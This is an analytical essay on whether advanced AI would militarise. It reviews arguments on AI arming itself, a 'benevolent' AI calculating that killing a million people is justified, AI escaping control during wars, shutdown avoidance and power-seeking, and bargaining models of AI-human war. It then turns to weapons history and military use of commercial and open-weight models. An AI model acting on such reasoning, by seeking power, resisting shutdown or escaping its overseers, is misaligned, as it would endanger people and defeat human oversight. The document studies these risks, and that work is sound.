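How heavily an AI would arm depends on how fast it improves and how many rivals it has. If one system races far ahead, it might win by subtle means, such as taking over its rivals' computers. Turchin and Denkenberger think military AI received little attention because most writers expected this kind of victory. If progress is slower, several systems of similar strength could appear, and each would have a reason to invest in more destructive weapons.

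A young AI might also be more brutal than a mature one, because it would have less time and skill for an elegant plan. It could try to provoke a nuclear war or release a fairly simple pathogen to stop new rivals from appearing, if it had a safe location and its own power supply.

Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time within a year, the second AI would typically arrive about eight hours after the first. They concede that most real teams work on narrow AI. With ten serious teams, the average gap would be about 33 days (365 ÷ 11). Past races suggest even longer gaps. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, cites Bostrom's study of six twentieth-century technology races, in which the follower was between one month and five years behind.

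A one-month lead could be enough for the first AI to become dominant if the lead grows, as Bostrom expects, but not if progress gets harder and the follower catches up. The race itself might also shrink the gap, because a team that learns its rival has started could launch its own system before it is ready.

### Why a benevolent AI might arm

On this view, even an AI with good intentions could be dangerous. An AI that wants to protect everyone from dangerous AIs has to be able to reach everyone, which is easier if it controls the world. It would prefer not to hurt people, but it might accept some deaths if its success were in doubt. Suppose it believes that its victory would save eight billion lives, and that an attack killing one million people would raise its chance of victory by one percentage point. The attack would then save 80 million lives on average, so an AI that only counts lives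 would go ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this reasoning to that of communists who accepted millions of deaths for an ideal society that never arrived.

Two benevolent AIs might fight each other. They could avoid this by merging, if their goals were close enough, or by showing each other their source code to prove they were friendly. But either could fake the code, so both might arm as a precaution. Because both care about people, one could also try to blackmail the other by threatening to torture humans.

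All this assumes that the AI weighs good consequences against bad and treats no act as forbidden. An AI that refused to kill innocent people would reject the attack even if the good consequences outweighed the bad. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest building AIs that cannot acquire dangerous new subgoals, but they warn that less restricted systems might then gain an advantage. They also suggest creating thousands or millions of AIs to balance one another, but this is hard to reconcile with their argument that rivals of similar strength would arm more heavily.

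### An AI that helps its owners

Turchin and Denkenberger's second argument, which does not require the AI to rebel early, is that an AI that cooperates with its owners should improve faster than one that revolts, and so get ahead of it. An AI that revolts has to escape and improve itself at the same time. These tasks conflict, because escaping favours a small program that watches its surroundings, while self-improvement may call for a larger one that concentrates on its own workings. The rebel also makes enemies of the people who could have repaired it, while a cooperative AI keeps their help.

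Owners who want power over the outside world, rather than answers to difficult mathematical problems, would gain most from such a partnership. Turchin and Denkenberger infer that these owners would probably be military or have military aims. A state that wants to defeat its rivals would give the AI computers, protection and weapons, and the AI would accept them because they also help with its own goals. The AI could still turn on its owners after they had won together. *Instrumental succession* argues that competition gives an AI and the people who control it a shared incentive to acquire resources and improve the AI's capabilities.

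This argument supports cooperation better than it supports military ownership. An AI that works with a software company has the same advantage over one that has to escape, and by the chapter's own account, companies lead the field and armies have rarely funded fundamental research. The chapter's case for a military winner depends on governments stepping in later, for instance by seizing civilian research.

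According to the chapter, an early version of the partnership appears in a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, which it calls *Investigation*. A character predicts that once the nuclear arms race reaches its limit, the superpowers will try to improve their commanders' brains. Since human brains cannot be improved, each side will build a strategic computer. Each computer will first demand to be made bigger because, as in chess, a machine that sees ten moves ahead beats one that sees eight or nine.

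The computers also need more information and more control over society. If one asks for money to increase steel production, a parliamentary debate could let the enemy get ahead, so parliament eventually loses its power to decide. People become pawns in a game between two machines, and Lem's character concludes that nuclear war would be less destructive. Each government gives up control to avoid falling behind the other, so neither computer has to rebel.

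*Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) distinguishes "ASI-enabled" war, which a state wages with a superintelligence, from "ASI-directed" war, which the superintelligence wages for itself. Lem's machines start in the first category and drift towards the second. In his earlier preprint, Draper notes that one kind of war can turn into the other. A government might order an AI to defeat an enemy and discover only afterwards that the AI had been using the war to escape its control. Outsiders, and perhaps the government too, could find it very hard to tell when the change happened.

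As a remedy, Draper proposes a universal peace treaty that would end existing conflicts and discourage states from using superintelligence for war. The treaty could weaken a government's reasons for arming an AI, but it is much less clear why an AI that wanted to dominate the world would respect it.

### Goals, rivals and the price of force

An AI would arm itself in the way Turchin and Denkenberger describe only if its goals had no limit in space or time, or at least extended across the Earth or required it to survive for a long time. An AI that only has to book a flight by Friday gains nothing from ruling the world. Limited tasks can still lead to attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face as a means to complete a task, which is not evidence of a drive to militarise.

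To have reason to arm itself, the AI must also face a real prospect of rivals it could defeat, and preparing to fight them must be safer than staying unarmed. In a world with strong governments, an AI caught collecting weapons could turn people who had tolerated it into enemies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work the chapter discusses, thinks an AI would be unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because this would be too visible, and would more probably seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, such as a biological weapon.

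Finally, the AI system has to gain more by force than by trade. In a formal model from 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares found that intelligent agents would trade and cooperate only while they gained more that way than by taking resources by force. War destroys things that both sides want, so a deal will often leave them better off. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) examines this choice using James Fearon's bargaining model of war.

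Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1. The AI has a 60% chance of winning everything in a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The AI expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and humanity expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any agreement that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than fighting.

Goldstein gives three reasons why they might fight anyway:

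- They may disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 80%, it will demand at least 0.7. If humans think that they have a 60% chance, they will offer it no more than 0.5.
- The balance of power may shift. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning today but will have an 80% chance next year. Humanity can expect 0.6 from fighting now, but next year the AI could demand at least 0.7 and leave humanity with 0.3. Humans might attack unless the AI could credibly promise not to use its new strength.
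- They may find it hard to agree on limits once a war starts. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities or stop at a border, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare.

An AI in this position might arm itself because it fears a human attack, even if it doesn't want to rule anyone. Goldstein also imagines AI systems pooling money for a police force to protect themselves from hostile humans and AIs, then expanding it until it could resist a small state. He suggests that humans could make war less likely by measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics.

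His analysis applies to AIs with roughly human levels of power. A much stronger system would have little reason to bargain. If it had a 99% chance of winning and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would demand about 99% of the resources. Trade therefore protects humanity best before superintelligence arrives.

### Whether instrumental convergence shows enough

Even when weapons would be useful to an AI, it might not seek them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that other writers often treat as one: power may help with many goals, intelligent agents may tend to pursue it, and they may pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

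Thorstad doubts that future AIs would be so badly misaligned as to lack such scruples. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that language models understand instructions better than a crude goal-maximiser would. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do during a long task when nobody had asked it about morality.

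He also criticises Alexander Turner and colleagues' 2021 mathematical argument for power-seeking. They showed that, under certain conditions, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more options open. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so most of these reward assignments favour avoiding it. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or choose one of three other outcomes. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, it has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on.

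Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters, where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland contained 96 states, the simplified version would give a 96% chance that the agent prefers to go there. Either designers can make most AIs harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what a trained AI will want. Thorstad finds the second more plausible because training does not pick goals at random.

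In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires create only biases towards certain choices. He identifies one bias towards preserving desires and another towards leaving less to chance. In a comment on an earlier draft, he says that plans which open up more choices benefit from being more numerous but suffer from being less predictable, and that he has no idea which effect would be stronger. War is highly unpredictable, which should count against starting one, at least until the AI is confident of victory.

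*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that self-preservation does not depend on a bias of this kind. If a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down too early makes the agent less successful by definition. This is a good reason to expect an AI with such a goal to regard early shutdown as a loss. But the AI would not necessarily use force to prevent it, since it might do better by persuading its owners to wait.

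An AI might also resist its owners to stop them from changing its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, a rational AI might let its owners retrain it, though it could still object to being shut down.

Other philosophers defend a version of the link between rationality and power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still hold that instrumental convergence suggests AIs will seek power and self-preservation, and they find the record of attempts to align AI with human values uninspiring. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a more limited defense. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that, on some versions of this definition,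 an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

Often, though, neither of two options clearly gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first option, because it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one should choose the second, because 25% is better than one in nine. Without knowing the agent's goals, nobody can say which option gives it more useful power. A choice between building weapons and building trust with humans could be similar.

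The prediction becomes stronger when near-absolute power is within reach, because such power would help with almost any goal. Tarsney notes that an agent might still decline to seek it if the attempt had serious downsides or the agent's prospects were already good. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0 and peaceful cooperation *v*. A bid for power is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than *v*. An AI that expects 0.6 from cooperation needs a chance of more than 60%, but one that expects its owners to delete it, and so puts *v* at 0.05, needs only more than 5%.

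An AI can also gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so willing to defer that any of them could choose the toppings. They come into conflict when they want different pizzas and refuse to defer. An AI would have most reason to disarm humans if its goals conflicted with theirs and they could stop it, so the argument again depends on whether its builders can give it goals that people can live with.

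## What happened to earlier technologies with military value

One way to check predictions about AGI is to look at what governments did with earlier technologies that had obvious military uses. The important details in each case are who held the technology, what made the state act, and whether anyone built a weapon with it.

### Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1945

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who had both fled the Nazis, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split and released a great deal of energy. No government or company owned the discovery, and university physicists everywhere could repeat the experiment. Toby Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that teams in many countries knew in advance how important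 the technology might be.

Some physicists tried to keep further fission research secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, asked colleagues in early 1939 to hold back their papers on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in April, and that same month German physicists alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb. American journals began withholding fission papers in 1940. This hid useful details, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing and wrote to Stalin that they must be building a weapon.

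Rendall and colleagues observe that AI development does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear race. By Flerov's test, a government should worry when a rival's best AI researchers stop publishing. But such silence is more ambiguous today, because companies also keep secrets from their competitors.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum names Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè among the other European physicists who feared this. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, and Werner Heisenberg still worked there. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. The programme stayed small for two years, until a British study in 1941 calculated that a bomb would need only about 11 kilograms of a rare form of uranium. The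 US Army took over in the summer of 1942, and the Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

Officials therefore spent very little out of fear alone, and committed large sums when they had both a frightening rival and a credible estimate that the weapon would work. This suggests that governments may do little about AGI while superintelligence sounds speculative, then move fast once someone shows them a feasible plan.

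NIST's *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle* attributes the whole bomb project to fear of a German weapon. The United States began its industrial effort in 1942. But by the end of that year, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial effort.

American leaders learned this only after General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as saying that this was eight months before the first American test.

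The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined it to deter Hitler, left before Christmas 1944, but hardly anyone else did. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that his colleagues were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. He also wrote that Groves had remarked at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In March 1945, the politician James Byrnes gave Roosevelt another reason to continue by warning him that Congress would investigate if so much money produced nothing.

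Fear of Germany explains why the programme started better than it explains why the bomb was used. As early as May 1943, the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered and less than seven years after the discovery in Berlin. The country was still at war with Japan, which gave officials a motive that a peacetime AI project would lack. Still, the scientists who had asked for the programme could not stop it when their reason for it disappeared. Einstein later called signing the letter the one great mistake of his life, though he thought the danger from Germany partly justified it.

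### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Writers on AI often cite this period because it is the closest precedent for one state holding superintelligence alone. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* asks how apt the comparison is. Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025), in *A Cold War Model for AI*, stress how quickly the monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence.

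The United States at first offered to give up its atomic monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations on its behalf that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The authority could inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. America would hand over its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first and governments to agree on inspection later. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it failed in the Security Council.

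The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Some American supporters of the plan expected Moscow to refuse it. The United States also tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations, which is unlikely to have helped the talks.

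Even sincere negotiators would have struggled with the order of the steps. Under the American version, the Soviet Union had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while trusting that America would eventually disarm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses the same difficulty for AI, namely how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to threaten their survival. A promise is credible only if the state would lose more than it could gain by breaking it, and the gains from overwhelming power could far exceed any damage to its reputation. Intentions can also change when leaders do. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, decisions about the bomb passed to Harry Truman, who had known almost nothing about it.

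A few people in the United States and allied countries wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. The mathematician John von Neumann, a RAND consultant from 1948, reasoned that Soviet spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design, so the Soviet Union would eventually build its own arsenal. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, quotes him as saying that war would then be inevitable and recommending that the United States attack first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of nuclear weapons. Truman did neither, and in 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war.

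The Soviet Union conceded very little during these four years. It consolidated its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The Western powers overcame the blockade by flying in food and coal, without using the bomb. Stalin's clearest response to the monopoly was to give his bomb project top priority within two weeks of Hiroshima. American weapons may have deterred him from going further, for instance by shooting down the supply planes, but no one can show what he would have done without them. Even if they did deter him, deterring an attack is easier than forcing a country to give something up.

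One reason for the monopoly's weakness was that the arsenal was tiny for most of it.

| Year | American nuclear bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | about 170 |

If the Soviet Union had been two years behind instead of four, the United States would have had only about 13 atomic bombs during its monopoly. Each weighed roughly 4.5 tonnes and took 39 men more than two days to assemble, and in 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

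Von Neumann was therefore right that the Soviet bomb was coming, but his remedy probably would not have worked. The American government also misjudged the timing. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date was mid-1953. Spies had sped up the Soviet project, though most historians think Soviet scientists would have needed only a few more years without them. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that a bomb was possible.

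The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence against assuming that a lead in AI would make other countries obey. Katzke and Futerman (2024) say in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to superintelligence depends on it resembling nuclear weapons, as a single development that shifts the balance of power immediately and dramatically. If the gains came gradually, rivals could keep pace with their own projects. The bomb itself fits this description poorly, because the United States needed about four years to build an arsenal that could do what people had feared in 1945.

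A cyberweapon needs no factory, so it would avoid the manufacturing delay that kept the American atomic arsenal small in 1946. A short lead in drones or interceptors, however, could end before the leading country had built many of them. A country leading in AI would also face nuclear-armed rivals, whereas the Soviet Union could not strike American cities with atomic weapons before 1949.

A temporary lead affects the two sides differently. Patell and Guest point out that a rival who expects to catch up needs reassurance only until then. The rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use one to destroy other countries. If it thinks each is 50% likely, given the ones before, it puts the overall danger at 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so modest reassurance might keep it from attacking. But within the leading state, von Neumann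 argued for war because the lead would not last. Truman's refusal to go to war is encouraging, although his own officers doubted they could win.

### Biological weapons

Unlike fission weapons, biological weapons came from a science that doctors and brewers already used. The United States started its programme during the Second World War and eventually stockpiled several agents, including anthrax. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the ban to all its members.

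Nixon gave up little that he needed. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter any biological attack. His advisers also saw that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had good reason to keep such weapons rare. Protests against the Vietnam War had also turned many Americans against chemical and biological weapons, which gave Nixon a political reason to act.

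The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that developed drugs and vaccines, and used it to hide weapons work by tens of thousands of people. Some of its plants made ordinary products but could switch to producing germs for weapons in wartime. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

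The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly the same biological weapons technology and made opposite choices about it, so the technology's properties cannot explain either choice. Some Soviet officials apparently thought the Americans were cheating too, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have shown otherwise. Without inspectors, the Soviets also had little reason to fear being caught. Their program is the closest historical match for a state hiding military AI inside a civilian institute, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, much as an office assistant and a hacking system can use the same chips.

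Biopreparat shows that civilian cover can work for well over a decade. The match is imperfect, however, because the state created Biopreparat rather than taking over an independent company.

### Early computers and the Strategic Computing Initiative

Armed forces paid for much of early computing. British codebreakers built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to read German messages. The US Army funded ENIAC to calculate the paths of artillery shells, but its first big job, in late 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In the 1950s the Air Force paid for SAGE, a network of computers that guided fighters towards incoming bombers. By the time SAGE was complete in the early 1960s, Soviet missiles had made much of it obsolete.

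Military money also created civilian markets that soon outgrew military demand. The US government bought practically all the integrated circuits sold in 1962, many of them for Minuteman missiles and the Apollo moon programme. By 1968 its share was about 37%, according to the economist John Tilton. The share fell because businesses wanted far more chips, not because the armed forces had lost interest in them.

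The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had supported university AI laboratories since the 1960s. In 1983 it announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan's "Fifth Generation" programme would take the lead in intelligent machines. DARPA wanted computers that could see, reason and understand speech, and promised the armed forces three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA first planned to spend $600 million over five years. By the time the programme ended in 1993, it had cost about $1 billion, according to *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

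DARPA expected faster chips to support better vision and reasoning software, which would make the demonstrations possible. The chips and parallel computers improved a great deal, but the software did not keep up. In its first public demonstration, in 1985, the Army's vehicle drove about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 kilometres an hour, and shadows could confuse it. Later versions went several times faster. Even so, DARPA dropped the vehicle as a showpiece in 1988 and cut back much of the AI work.

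Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative failed to produce machine intelligence, though it left useful research behind. DARPA had a military success in related work with DART, a planning program that helped schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. An agency director claimed that DART had repaid 30 years of spending on AI.

The Manhattan Project and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme both began with a government that feared a foreign rival and set aside large sums for a weapon. Physicists in 1942 had a sound theory of how a bomb would work, but nobody in 1983 knew how to make a machine that could reliably recognise a road. Military demand can speed up a technology once people understand its principles, but it may achieve little before then. If nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence, a crash programme could resemble Strategic Computing more than the Manhattan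 Project. People who think today's methods need only more chips and power would expect it to be more like the Manhattan Project.

Japan's programme also failed to reach its most ambitious goals, so the United States had again overestimated a competitor. In the late 1950s, American politicians had warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite pictures showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. Rendall and colleagues suspect that something similar is happening now and note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying about a race with China. The refugees who feared Heisenberg were also wrong, although they had no comparable commercial interest.

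### Bans on weather weapons and blinding lasers

States have sometimes agreed to give up a weapon, as they did with weather modification. From 1967 to 1972 the United States flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos into South Vietnam, hoping to turn the roads to mud. Nobody could establish how much extra rain fell. After journalists exposed the operation, the superpowers negotiated the Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in May 1977.

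The convention bans hostile changes to the environment only if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". An understanding attached by the negotiators defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season. The convention does not ban research, and a government could sign it without giving up any technique that had clearly worked.

Blinding lasers are a harder case because by 1995 the technology was good enough for armies to want it. A Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army was about to produce one that attached to a rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons, and in October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser the same month.

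These lasers would have worked, so states do sometimes ban effective weapons. But armies lost little by giving them up. The protocol still allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot him instead. American officers also had to consider what a cheap blinding weapon would do to their own pilots. Public revulsion was probably important too, because it let governments benefit politically from the ban.

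Governments found aircraft much harder to give up. In 1899 the leading powers agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new craft. The ban lasted five years, and soon afterwards aircraft were adding to the slaughter of the First World War (Simonite, 2017). Gregory Allen, a defence analyst, told Simonite that "some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible" and that militaries had come to see AI the same way.

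These cases differ in how much a state would lose by giving up the weapon and relying on alternatives. The lasers had good substitutes, while no balloon or cavalry patrol could do the work of a 1916 aeroplane. If this pattern holds, states might ban a narrow military use of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, long before they would give up AI for planning or intelligence. Superintelligence would be very hard to renounce if governments expected it to be decisive, unless they feared that they could not control it. None of the earlier bans tests that exception, because none involved a weapon that governments feared might act on its own against them.

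### Allen and Chan's four comparisons

The best-known systematic comparison is *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study by Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center. It compares AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology on destructive potential, cost, complexity, civilian usefulness and ease of monitoring. Allen and Chan thought AI's effect on war might rival that of nuclear weapons, but that AI would be far more useful to civilians and harder to monitor. They also expected some military uses of AI to be cheap and simple enough for weak states and small groups.

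They drew several lessons from the four cases:

- A radical technology makes governments consider radical policies. The Baruch Plan and preventive war both count as examples.
- Arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but states can still manage them. Allen and Chan thought an outright ban on military AI unrealistic and recommended pursuing safety instead.
- A government has to promote an industry and restrain it at the same time. After the Second World War, Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighters that fought Western pilots in Korea.
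- Safety improved when the government set up organisations responsible for it and paid for them properly.
- A country's interests change as its technology does. The United States developed biological weapons while they were difficult to make, and turned against them when they threatened to become cheap.

The last lesson is the most useful for predicting what a country that leads in AI would do. It implies that the United States would favour limits on military AI if small states could copy it easily, and resist them if only a superpower could afford it. Allen and Chan wrote before frontier models required data centres worth billions of dollars. Their description of AI as "cheap" now fits using a finished model much better than building one, so the lesson supports both predictions. An American government might try to stop others from getting the models while arming itself with them, as it did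 with nuclear weapons after 1945.

The choice of cases also limits the conclusions. Allen and Chan wanted precedents for a technology that would transform national security, so they picked four that already had. Studying these cases is a sensible way to learn how governments manage such technologies, but it cannot show how often a promising technology goes on to transform national security.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

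Lists of famous weapons are likely to overstate how often technologies are weaponised, because people remember the ones that became weapons. Few people remember the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the United States spent about $1 billion before cancelling it in 1961. Armed forces used fission, aircraft, computers and cloud seeding, and they built and stockpiled biological weapons. Blinding lasers are the only one of the six technologies here for which states stopped most of the weapons before they reached the troops. Even if these six were a random sample, five out of six would be compatible with a true rate of weaponisation anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

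The six cases also involve the same two superpowers and influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet decision to keep biological weapons came out of the same rivalry that produced the missile gap.

AI differs from most of these technologies in who owns it. No one owned fission when governments became interested, so they built the industry themselves, and Biopreparat belonged to the Soviet state. Patell and Guest observe that private companies now seem to have the strongest motive and ability to develop powerful AI. A government that wants it has to buy it, seize it or compete with firms that already employ many of the experts. But private ownership may not reassure foreign governments. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military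 researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The Chinese researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

AI also has far more uses than any of the weapons that states have banned. Katzke and Futerman think this matters less than it seems, because a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI and would not yet be part of the wider economy. Inspections have worked under those conditions before. The argument is reasonable for a huge, dedicated training project, but it fails if superintelligence emerges from the models companies already sell to the public and the data centres that run them, which is how the leading laboratories are trying to build it.

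The best precedent may be electricity rather than any single weapon. *Engines of Power* (2023), by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, makes this comparison and argues that general-purpose technologies change armed forces slowly, through many separate applications and the strength of the whole economy. Electricity gave armies radios, searchlights and better factories, but no country dominated the world by generating it first. The comparison fails if AI can speed up its own development by designing better AI, because electricity had no equivalent ability.

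## How a civilian AGI project can be put to military use

A government that wants a private company's AGI for its armed forces can buy the system, bargain for wider use, punish the company if it refuses, order it to comply, or build a state programme around the company's staff and computers. The US government has already tried or threatened most of these with today's models.

### What has to change in the model

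A language model is mostly a file of weights. Producing the weights is the expensive part, and the same weights serve civilian and military users, so an army starts with a finished model. It installs a copy on computers cleared for secret data, asks for a version that refuses fewer requests, and connects the model to its own records and software.

Claude, made by the American laboratory Anthropic, is a well-documented example. US intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024, and the Pentagon has had dedicated versions called Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the commercial Claude to follow human values, monitors it with safeguards that can intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards only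 record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Its usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

Which version of a model an organisation uses makes a practical difference. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. An army using that version to plan air strikes would presumably get many more refusals.

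Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model stays the same until it is replaced, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each replacement first. Anthropic still decides how to train the next model, and it can hold the Pentagon to a contract, though it has no technical means of enforcing one.

### Models that anyone can download

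A developer that publishes a model's weights has little control over how the model is used. Anyone can copy the file, run it on private computers and train it further until it stops refusing requests. The licence may forbid military use, but the developer usually cannot tell who is using the model and cannot recall the copies. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* recounts that Philip Zelikow and colleagues stressed in 2024 that such a release is irreversible. They wanted governments to be able to evaluate models before release.

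A licence can do little to prevent military use of a model. Meta's terms for its Llama models banned such use, but in June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a system they had built on a Llama model. They had trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. When Reuters reported this in November 2024, Meta said the use was unauthorised, but the company had no way to stop it.

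ChatBIT shows that a civilian model can be converted to military use with few resources, but not that the resulting model works well. Meta pointed out that the researchers had used very little data compared with the trillions of words used to train a modern model. An AGI could be converted in the same way only if someone, possibly a thief, published its weights.

### Selling by choice

If a company is willing, the government can use an ordinary contract to put its AGI project to military use. This requires the company's consent, which employees can influence. In 2018 thousands of Google's workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other firms took over the work.

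Within seven years most of the leading American laboratories had moved the other way.

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses, but kept one on developing weapons |
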